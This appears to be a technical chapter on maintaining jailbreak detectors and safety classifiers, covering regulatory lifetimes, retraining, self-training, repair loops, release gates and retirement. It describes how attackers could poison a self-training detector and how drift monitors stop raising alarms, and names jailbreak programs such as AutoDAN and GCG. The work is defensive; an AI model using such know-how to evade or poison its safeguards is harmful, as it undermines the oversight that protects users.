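The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stated lifetime, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to have a written plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. When an independent body certifies a high-risk system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system, after which the body has to reassess it. Those periods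 seem too long for a jailbreak classifier. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so its safeguards may fall outside these articles.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow the code agree to report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

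OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026, describes how the company applies the code. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. These conditions are much like the voiding events in the sample claim. Every six months, it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

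- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities handles drift poorly, because a safeguard can decay as attackers improve even if the model stays the same. OpenAI does commit to an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, so a known failure should lead to one. An unnoticed failure might not, because the six-monthly decision doesn't require retesting the safeguards. The company may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

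Medical devices offer a working model for components that need frequent changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review significant changes to a device's software before the manufacturer can introduce them. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a plan has three parts:

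- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results it has to achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service.

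A safeguard's plan could authorise weekly retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks, as long as each new version stayed within the error ceiling and false-positive limit, both on a fixed test set and on fresh attacks. A reviewer would then approve the procedure once instead of 52 versions a year. Switching to a different type of classifier or adopting a new policy would need a separate review. The comparison is weakest where the plan has to describe changes in advance, because a team can't describe attacks that nobody has invented and can only set out how it will respond to them.

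None of the code, OpenAI's framework or the FDA's plans requires anyone to state how long a safeguard will remain fit for service. Article 13 of the AI Act does require the instructions for a high-risk system to give its expected lifetime, along with any necessary maintenance and how often to carry it out. But that lifetime applies to the whole system, so a provider could state five years with weekly retraining and never work out how long the safeguard would last if the retraining stopped.

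## Retraining, repairing or retiring a safeguard

When a claim lapses or an alarm turns out to be real, the team can move the threshold, recalibrate the scores, add examples or rules, retrain the component or replace it. The quicker options repair less, so teams often use one to limit the damage while they work on a slower one.

Moving the threshold changes a single number. Recalibrating uses recent labelled items to re-estimate the probability of harm each score represents. If the scores stay in the same order, recalibration can't catch anything that a new threshold wouldn't, because the same items still rank highest. It helps more when the team recalibrates each language or type of request separately.

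The retraining figures in the table come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes updates to a guard model that the security company Sangfor sells. The other rows are rough guides.

| Response | What it takes | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A sample of recent harmless traffic | Minutes | More innocent users blocked, and no help against attacks that score like harmless requests |
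| Recalibrate | A few hundred recent labelled items | As long as the labelling takes | The scores no longer separate harmful from harmless |
| Add examples or rules | One or more examples of the new attack | Hours | Attackers vary the attack |
| Retrain | About 4,000 generated examples and 2 hours of staff time | 16 to 24 hours, or 40 to 90 by hand | The component forgets old attacks or learns wrong labels |
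| Replace | A new component and a full set of tests | Probably weeks | New blind spots and an unknown decay curve |

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labels are usually the most expensive part of retraining. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested whether a jailbreak detector could do without new ones through self-training:

1. People label the first month of traffic, and the team trains a detector on it.
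2. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts.
3. The team adds those prompts and labels to the training data and trains a new detector.

The researchers compared this with a frozen detector and one they retrained every week on correct labels for every prompt. The table gives recall averaged over ten runs.

| Detector | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
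|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of each week's new jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones that the current detector labeled them correctly, and training on them prepared the next version for the following week. Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. In the final month of data, both schedules reached 99.7% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 94.5% for the frozen detector.

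### Where self-training broke down

The method depended on a good first detector. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at all. At 0.3%, its recall depended on how often they retrained it:

| Retraining interval | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
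| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Self-training every two months did not improve recall, since the frozen detector also had 95.5%. A longer interval gives jailbreaks more time to change before the old detector labels them, and a weak detector mislabels more of them. The interval made little difference when the labels were correct.

TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, had the same difficulty. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 93.5% when frozen, 94.6% when trained on its own labels and 99.7% when trained on correct ones. Retraining only the final layer of the larger model lowered its recall from 96.4% to 95.6% with its own labels but raised it to 99.9% with correct ones. Both models could learn to recognise the new jailbreaks, but their own labels weren't accurate enough to train them to do it.

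To save computing power, the researchers tried retraining the full detector on only the prompts it was least sure about. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8% with the most uncertain half of the data and to 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth, both below the frozen detector's 98.0%. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, so selecting them concentrates its mistakes in the training data.

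The researchers ran each of these variations only once, and the frozen detector's recall varied by about two percentage points between runs. A gap of half a point could therefore be due to chance. The gaps of four or five points between self-labels and correct labels in the smaller models are more convincing.

Training on difficult items alone may give poor results even when the labels are correct. Ming and colleagues checked their labels before training, but a model trained only on difficult examples caught 89.9% of harmful requests for help with gambling and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. After they added some easy examples, it caught 98.9% and flagged 1.5%.

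A team can also update a classifier with a small, carefully chosen set of examples labelled by people. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updated a toxic comment classifier with 800 labelled examples, a mixture of likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers.

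Some of the extra recall in the second gain came from flagging more of everything. The published accuracy and recall imply that the false positive rate on that set rose from about 63% to 71%, while on the later comments it stayed at about 21%. Xin and colleagues also report that updating on their selected examples worked better than updating on 800 random ones. But the random update had both lower recall and fewer misses as a share of all comments, which is impossible if both methods were tested on the same comments.

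### Poisoning

Self-training can make a detector worse at catching an attack it already misses. If 100 AutoDAN prompts arrived in a week, the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* would label about 91 harmless, and the next version would learn from those labels. Each round of retraining could make the mistake harder to correct.

An attacker could do this deliberately by sending many prompts that pass and waiting for the next update. The *JailbreaksOverTime* experiments didn't test this. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat before their system generates any training data, partly to keep attackers from poisoning that data. A team that wants to automate more could limit how many training examples one account can contribute and check every new version on a fixed set of human-labelled items.

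### Recognising jailbreaks by what they do

*JailbreaksOverTime* also presents a way to find attacks that look unlike anything in the training data. The method, called active monitoring, tests whether a prompt still works when the request inside it changes:

1. It keeps only prompts that drew a harmful reply from the model.
2. A language model separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it.
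3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

The variety matters because some prompts are written for one purpose. A long story designed to produce violent text may keep doing so whatever request the system inserts, and would count as only one kind of harm.

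The researchers compared the two methods on AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from the training data. These are the detection rates among prompts that produced harmful replies:

| Attack program | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

Active monitoring did worse than the detector on the handwritten jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts. In the hypothetical service with 12 million requests a month, that rate would mean about 120,000 false alarms a month, too many for the monitor's flags to be used automatically as training labels.

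Active monitoring is better suited to finding examples for people to review. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% produced harmful replies, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months of data. However, it depends on a filter that recognises harmful replies, and on the small test model being vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the guarded model.

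### Repairing a classifier from the outside

Sandoval and Topcu describe a complete maintenance loop, called regime-conditional verification, that leaves the classifier unchanged for as long as possible. It starts from the fact that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by letting harm through, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless.

They therefore trained two probes on the classifier's internal activations, one for each verdict. Each probe estimates the probability that its verdict is wrong, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is above one half. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes matched the deployer's policy more often than a single shared probe did.

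Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items each classifier had missed. The false positive rate rose in three of the six classifier-dataset combinations and fell in the other three. For Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix dataset, the probes caught 35% of the misses while the false positive rate fell from 4.1% to 2.6%.

The same estimates drive the maintenance loop:

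1. **Alarm:** A monitor counts the verdicts that the probes consider doubtful, and raises an alarm when the count stays high.
2. **Audit:** Reviewers label 300 items with the same mix as current traffic, and the team refits the probes.
3. **Gate:** The team tests the repaired system on 300 other labelled items. Its recall can be at most five percentage points below the level before the drift, and its false positive rate at most five points above.
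4. **Another attempt:** If the repair fails, reviewers label 300 more items, for up to four rounds.
5. **Escalation:** If the fourth round fails, the team fine-tunes the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the loop on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns, each repeated ten times. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but the median attack rate when it did was 11.5% of incoming traffic.

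The campaigns were categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, that the researchers had left out of the probes' training. Nobody was trying to evade the classifier or the monitor. Each campaign grew steadily from nothing to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items, so about 420 of its items would have arrived before a typical alarm, when it made up 11.5% of traffic. In the hypothetical service, that share would be about 1.4 million requests a month, more than a thousand times the usual number of harmful ones. For rare harms, a team would have to start the loop when a seeded test fails, a reviewer finds a case or someone outside reports one.

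False alarms also use up labels. The monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams without drift, and each alarm would require at least 600 labels, 300 for the audit and 300 for the gate.

The loop repaired 79 of the 100 episodes within its label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels and the maximum was 1,500. But recall improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, was unchanged in 27 and fell slightly in 8. The gate checks whether the system is still close to its old standard, so it can accept a repair that changed very little. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, the loop repaired 87 episodes, and the other 13 never passed.

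Sandoval and Topcu carried out the final step, fine-tuning, in one episode. It raised the classifier's own recall by 6.3 points, but the false positive rate was too high in four of five training runs until they refitted the probes. The original classifier with refitted probes had failed earlier because the gate was small, but it passed when they tested it on 2,820 items, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

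A 300-item gate in that episode contained only 47 harmful items and required recall of about 76%, five points below the original 81%. A system whose recall was still 81% would fail it about one time in six, while one whose recall had fallen to 72% would pass about 30% of the time.

After each repair, the monitor treated the new mix of traffic, including the attack, as normal. In the longest series, four repairs left a reference sample that was 54% attack material, and the next campaign raised no alarm. Two of the five series ended this way. A team can check for this problem by replaying an old campaign after each repair to see whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

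### Responding to a new attack within hours

A team that has seen one example of a new jailbreak doesn't have to wait for hundreds more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model study one successful example of each attack strategy and write about 1,000 variants with different harmful requests. They then used the variants to update the system's defences in five ways:

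- fine-tuning the guard model that screens requests
- writing text-matching rules
- training a simple classifier on embeddings
- showing the guard model the most similar known attacks alongside each request
- adding protective instructions to the end of each request

Fine-tuning worked best, cutting the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and of modified versions by 93.6%. The researchers reset the guard's threshold afterwards to keep its refusal rate the same, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often overall. Text-matching rules also stopped most attacks of the original kind but did much worse on modified ones. Fine-tuning with the generated variants left an average attack success rate of about 1.3%, compared with 12% without them.

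These experiments used models and attacks from 2024 and earlier. They also assumed that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak after it happened, which is often the hardest part.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that part. Their guard, built on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of its training data. It treats distant prompts as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. Across ten types of attack, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt.

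The updates used only real jailbreaks that the guard had flagged as unfamiliar. In service, it would also flag unfamiliar harmless requests. The published figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, which would be more than 400,000 a month in the hypothetical service. Training on all of those as attacks would teach the guard to block harmless requests. One of the ten attacks translated harmful requests into Zulu, and the experiment didn't test whether the updated guard would still accept harmless requests in Zulu.

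Ming and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tested the same method on six new threats. For two kinds of misinformation, the requests were ordinary text on unfamiliar subjects, so the guard never flagged them and never updated. For the other four, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples.

Their own system relies on people to identify new jailbreak techniques. For new categories of harm, it also groups conversations that are unlike the training data and sends a group to reviewers once it contains at least 30 conversations. After a reviewer confirms the threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. For a new category, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, so a guard that blocks every mention of that subject, such as gambling, would fail the test.

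Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were also weak in that language. Staff then took over. The team reporting these results includes the vendor's staff, but the updates responded to real failures on customer traffic, which is rare in this field.

Other recent systems train a guard against an attacker that keeps improving. *DARWIN* (2026) reports an average recall of 95.0% across nine benchmarks for one such guard, although a benchmark average doesn't show how long the guard would keep working once deployed. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a self-updating defence with an F1 score of 95.8%.

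### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining costs money, while infrequent retraining lets more harm through. If the miss rate rises in a straight line and each retraining returns it to its starting level, the cheapest interval in months is:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*e* × *H* × *g*))

- *c* is the cost of one retraining.
- *e* is the cost of one missed harmful request.
- *H* is the number of harmful requests a month.
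- *g* is the monthly rise in the miss rate.

Suppose retraining costs $3,000, the miss rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a month and the service receives 1,200 harmful requests a month. If each miss costs $1,000, the team should retrain every month. If each miss costs $10, the best interval is ten months. A limit on the error rate may require a much shorter interval.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, don't assume a straight line. Their method uses the performance of past versions to forecast how the current model and a retrained one would do, then compares the total costs. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile over *M* periods:

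number of retrainings ≤ *M* − √(α/*L*)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every item wrong for one period, and *L* is the most that one more period of new data can change the error rate. With $10 misses, α is 3,000/(10 × 1,200) = 0.25 and *L* is 0.005, so the team should retrain at most four times in a year. If this limit is below one, retraining isn't worth the cost.

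Retraining after every drift alarm ignores these costs. Regol and colleagues tested this on electricity price data. When retraining was expensive, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained, but a standard drift detector triggered one retraining on average. When retraining was cheap, the best schedule retrained between five and six times, and the detector still triggered only one retraining. The forecasting method averaged 0.1 retrainings in the expensive case and 2.5 in the cheap one. None of their seven datasets involved a safety classifier, and a forecast based on past versions can't predict a sudden new jailbreak.

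*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that a shift matters only if it affects the items the model has to judge. If studio apartment prices change but users ask only about mansions, retraining a price model gains little. Similarly, if users start writing more poetry and a safeguard judges the poems correctly, the team has little reason to retrain it because of that change.

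### Forgetting old attacks

Training on new examples can overwrite what a model learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to change less of the model. Yang and colleagues trained a guard model on new attacks using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Afterwards, the model's F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80% with full fine-tuning and 85% with LoRA.

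They also trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every held-out prompt. But they tested it on each attack just after training it on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still detected the first attack after training on the tenth.

Ming and colleagues instead trained each version from the original base model on all the data they had kept. The guard's F1 score on the first new threat, harmful requests in classical Chinese, was 96.7% after the update that covered that threat and 96.2% five updates later. Starting from the base model also lets the team discard a bad update completely.

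The disadvantage is that the training data keeps growing. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that its approach could become too expensive over several years. Ming and colleagues kept 50% to 70% of each new batch, so six updates added about 14,000 examples to the original 200,000.

### The release gate

A retrained component needs to pass a test on both new and old attacks before it replaces the current version. Sangfor's system releases a new version only if that version has an F1 score of at least 95% on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one.

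This gate's use of F1 could cause trouble elsewhere, because a good F1 score can hide a high false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a guard with 96% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 score above 95%. At the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic, the hypothetical service would block about 600,000 harmless requests a month instead of 12,000.

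Second, the gate compares each version with the one before. The score on an old threat could fall five points in every update, or 30 points over six updates, without any version failing. Sandoval and Topcu's loop has the same weakness, because each accepted repair sets the standard for the next. Sangfor's published results show no such decline, but a fixed minimum score would rule it out.

A safer gate would have these conditions:

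- **New attack:** The miss rate is below the error ceiling on variants that the team kept out of training.
- **Old attacks:** The miss rate for each family is below a fixed limit that doesn't move between versions.
- **Harmless traffic:** The false positive rate is within its limit on a recent sample, including harmless requests that resemble the new attack.
- **Way back:** The team can restore the previous version within minutes.

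When a component is tested against many families of old attacks, even a good one will probably fail a few tests by chance. The team can retest it on fresh items from the families it failed, as long as it sets the rule for retesting in advance. Otherwise the team may keep retesting until the component passes. If the component is one of several layers, the other layers' ledger entries also need updating.

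The lifetime clock restarts when the new version enters service, but it may not last as long as the old version. If the new version starts with a miss rate of 1% instead of 0.2%, and the rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a month, it will reach a 2% ceiling after 2 months instead of 3.6.

### When to retire a component

Repeated failure at the gate is one reason to stop repairing a component. In the 13 episodes that Sandoval and Topcu's loop never repaired, more labels from the same source didn't help. The classifier's activations may not have contained the necessary information, or the gate's test set may have been too small to recognise a good repair. A team can use a larger test set to find out which explanation is right before replacing the component.

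A component may also have become redundant. The team can check by running seeded tests with the component switched off in an isolated copy of the service. If other layers catch everything it used to catch, removing it will reduce false positives and save computing power. The tests should include old attacks, because attackers may return to them once the component is gone.

Replacing an old detector with a newer product doesn't always improve detection. *JailbreaksOverTime* also tested PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a frozen detector trained on one month of similar data. Replacing the frozen detector with PromptGuard would have increased missed jailbreaks from 2.0% to 13.1%.

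To avoid this, the team can first run the replacement in a shadow deployment and label the items that the old and new components classify differently. For a short time after the switch, the team can let both components block requests, which protects against gaps in the new one but adds the old one's false positives.

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful reply can do serious damage, because the operator can only respond after seeing an attack succeed. For requests that carry this risk, the team needs a stricter fallback ready before the component fails, even if that means refusing a whole subject until the repair passes the gate.
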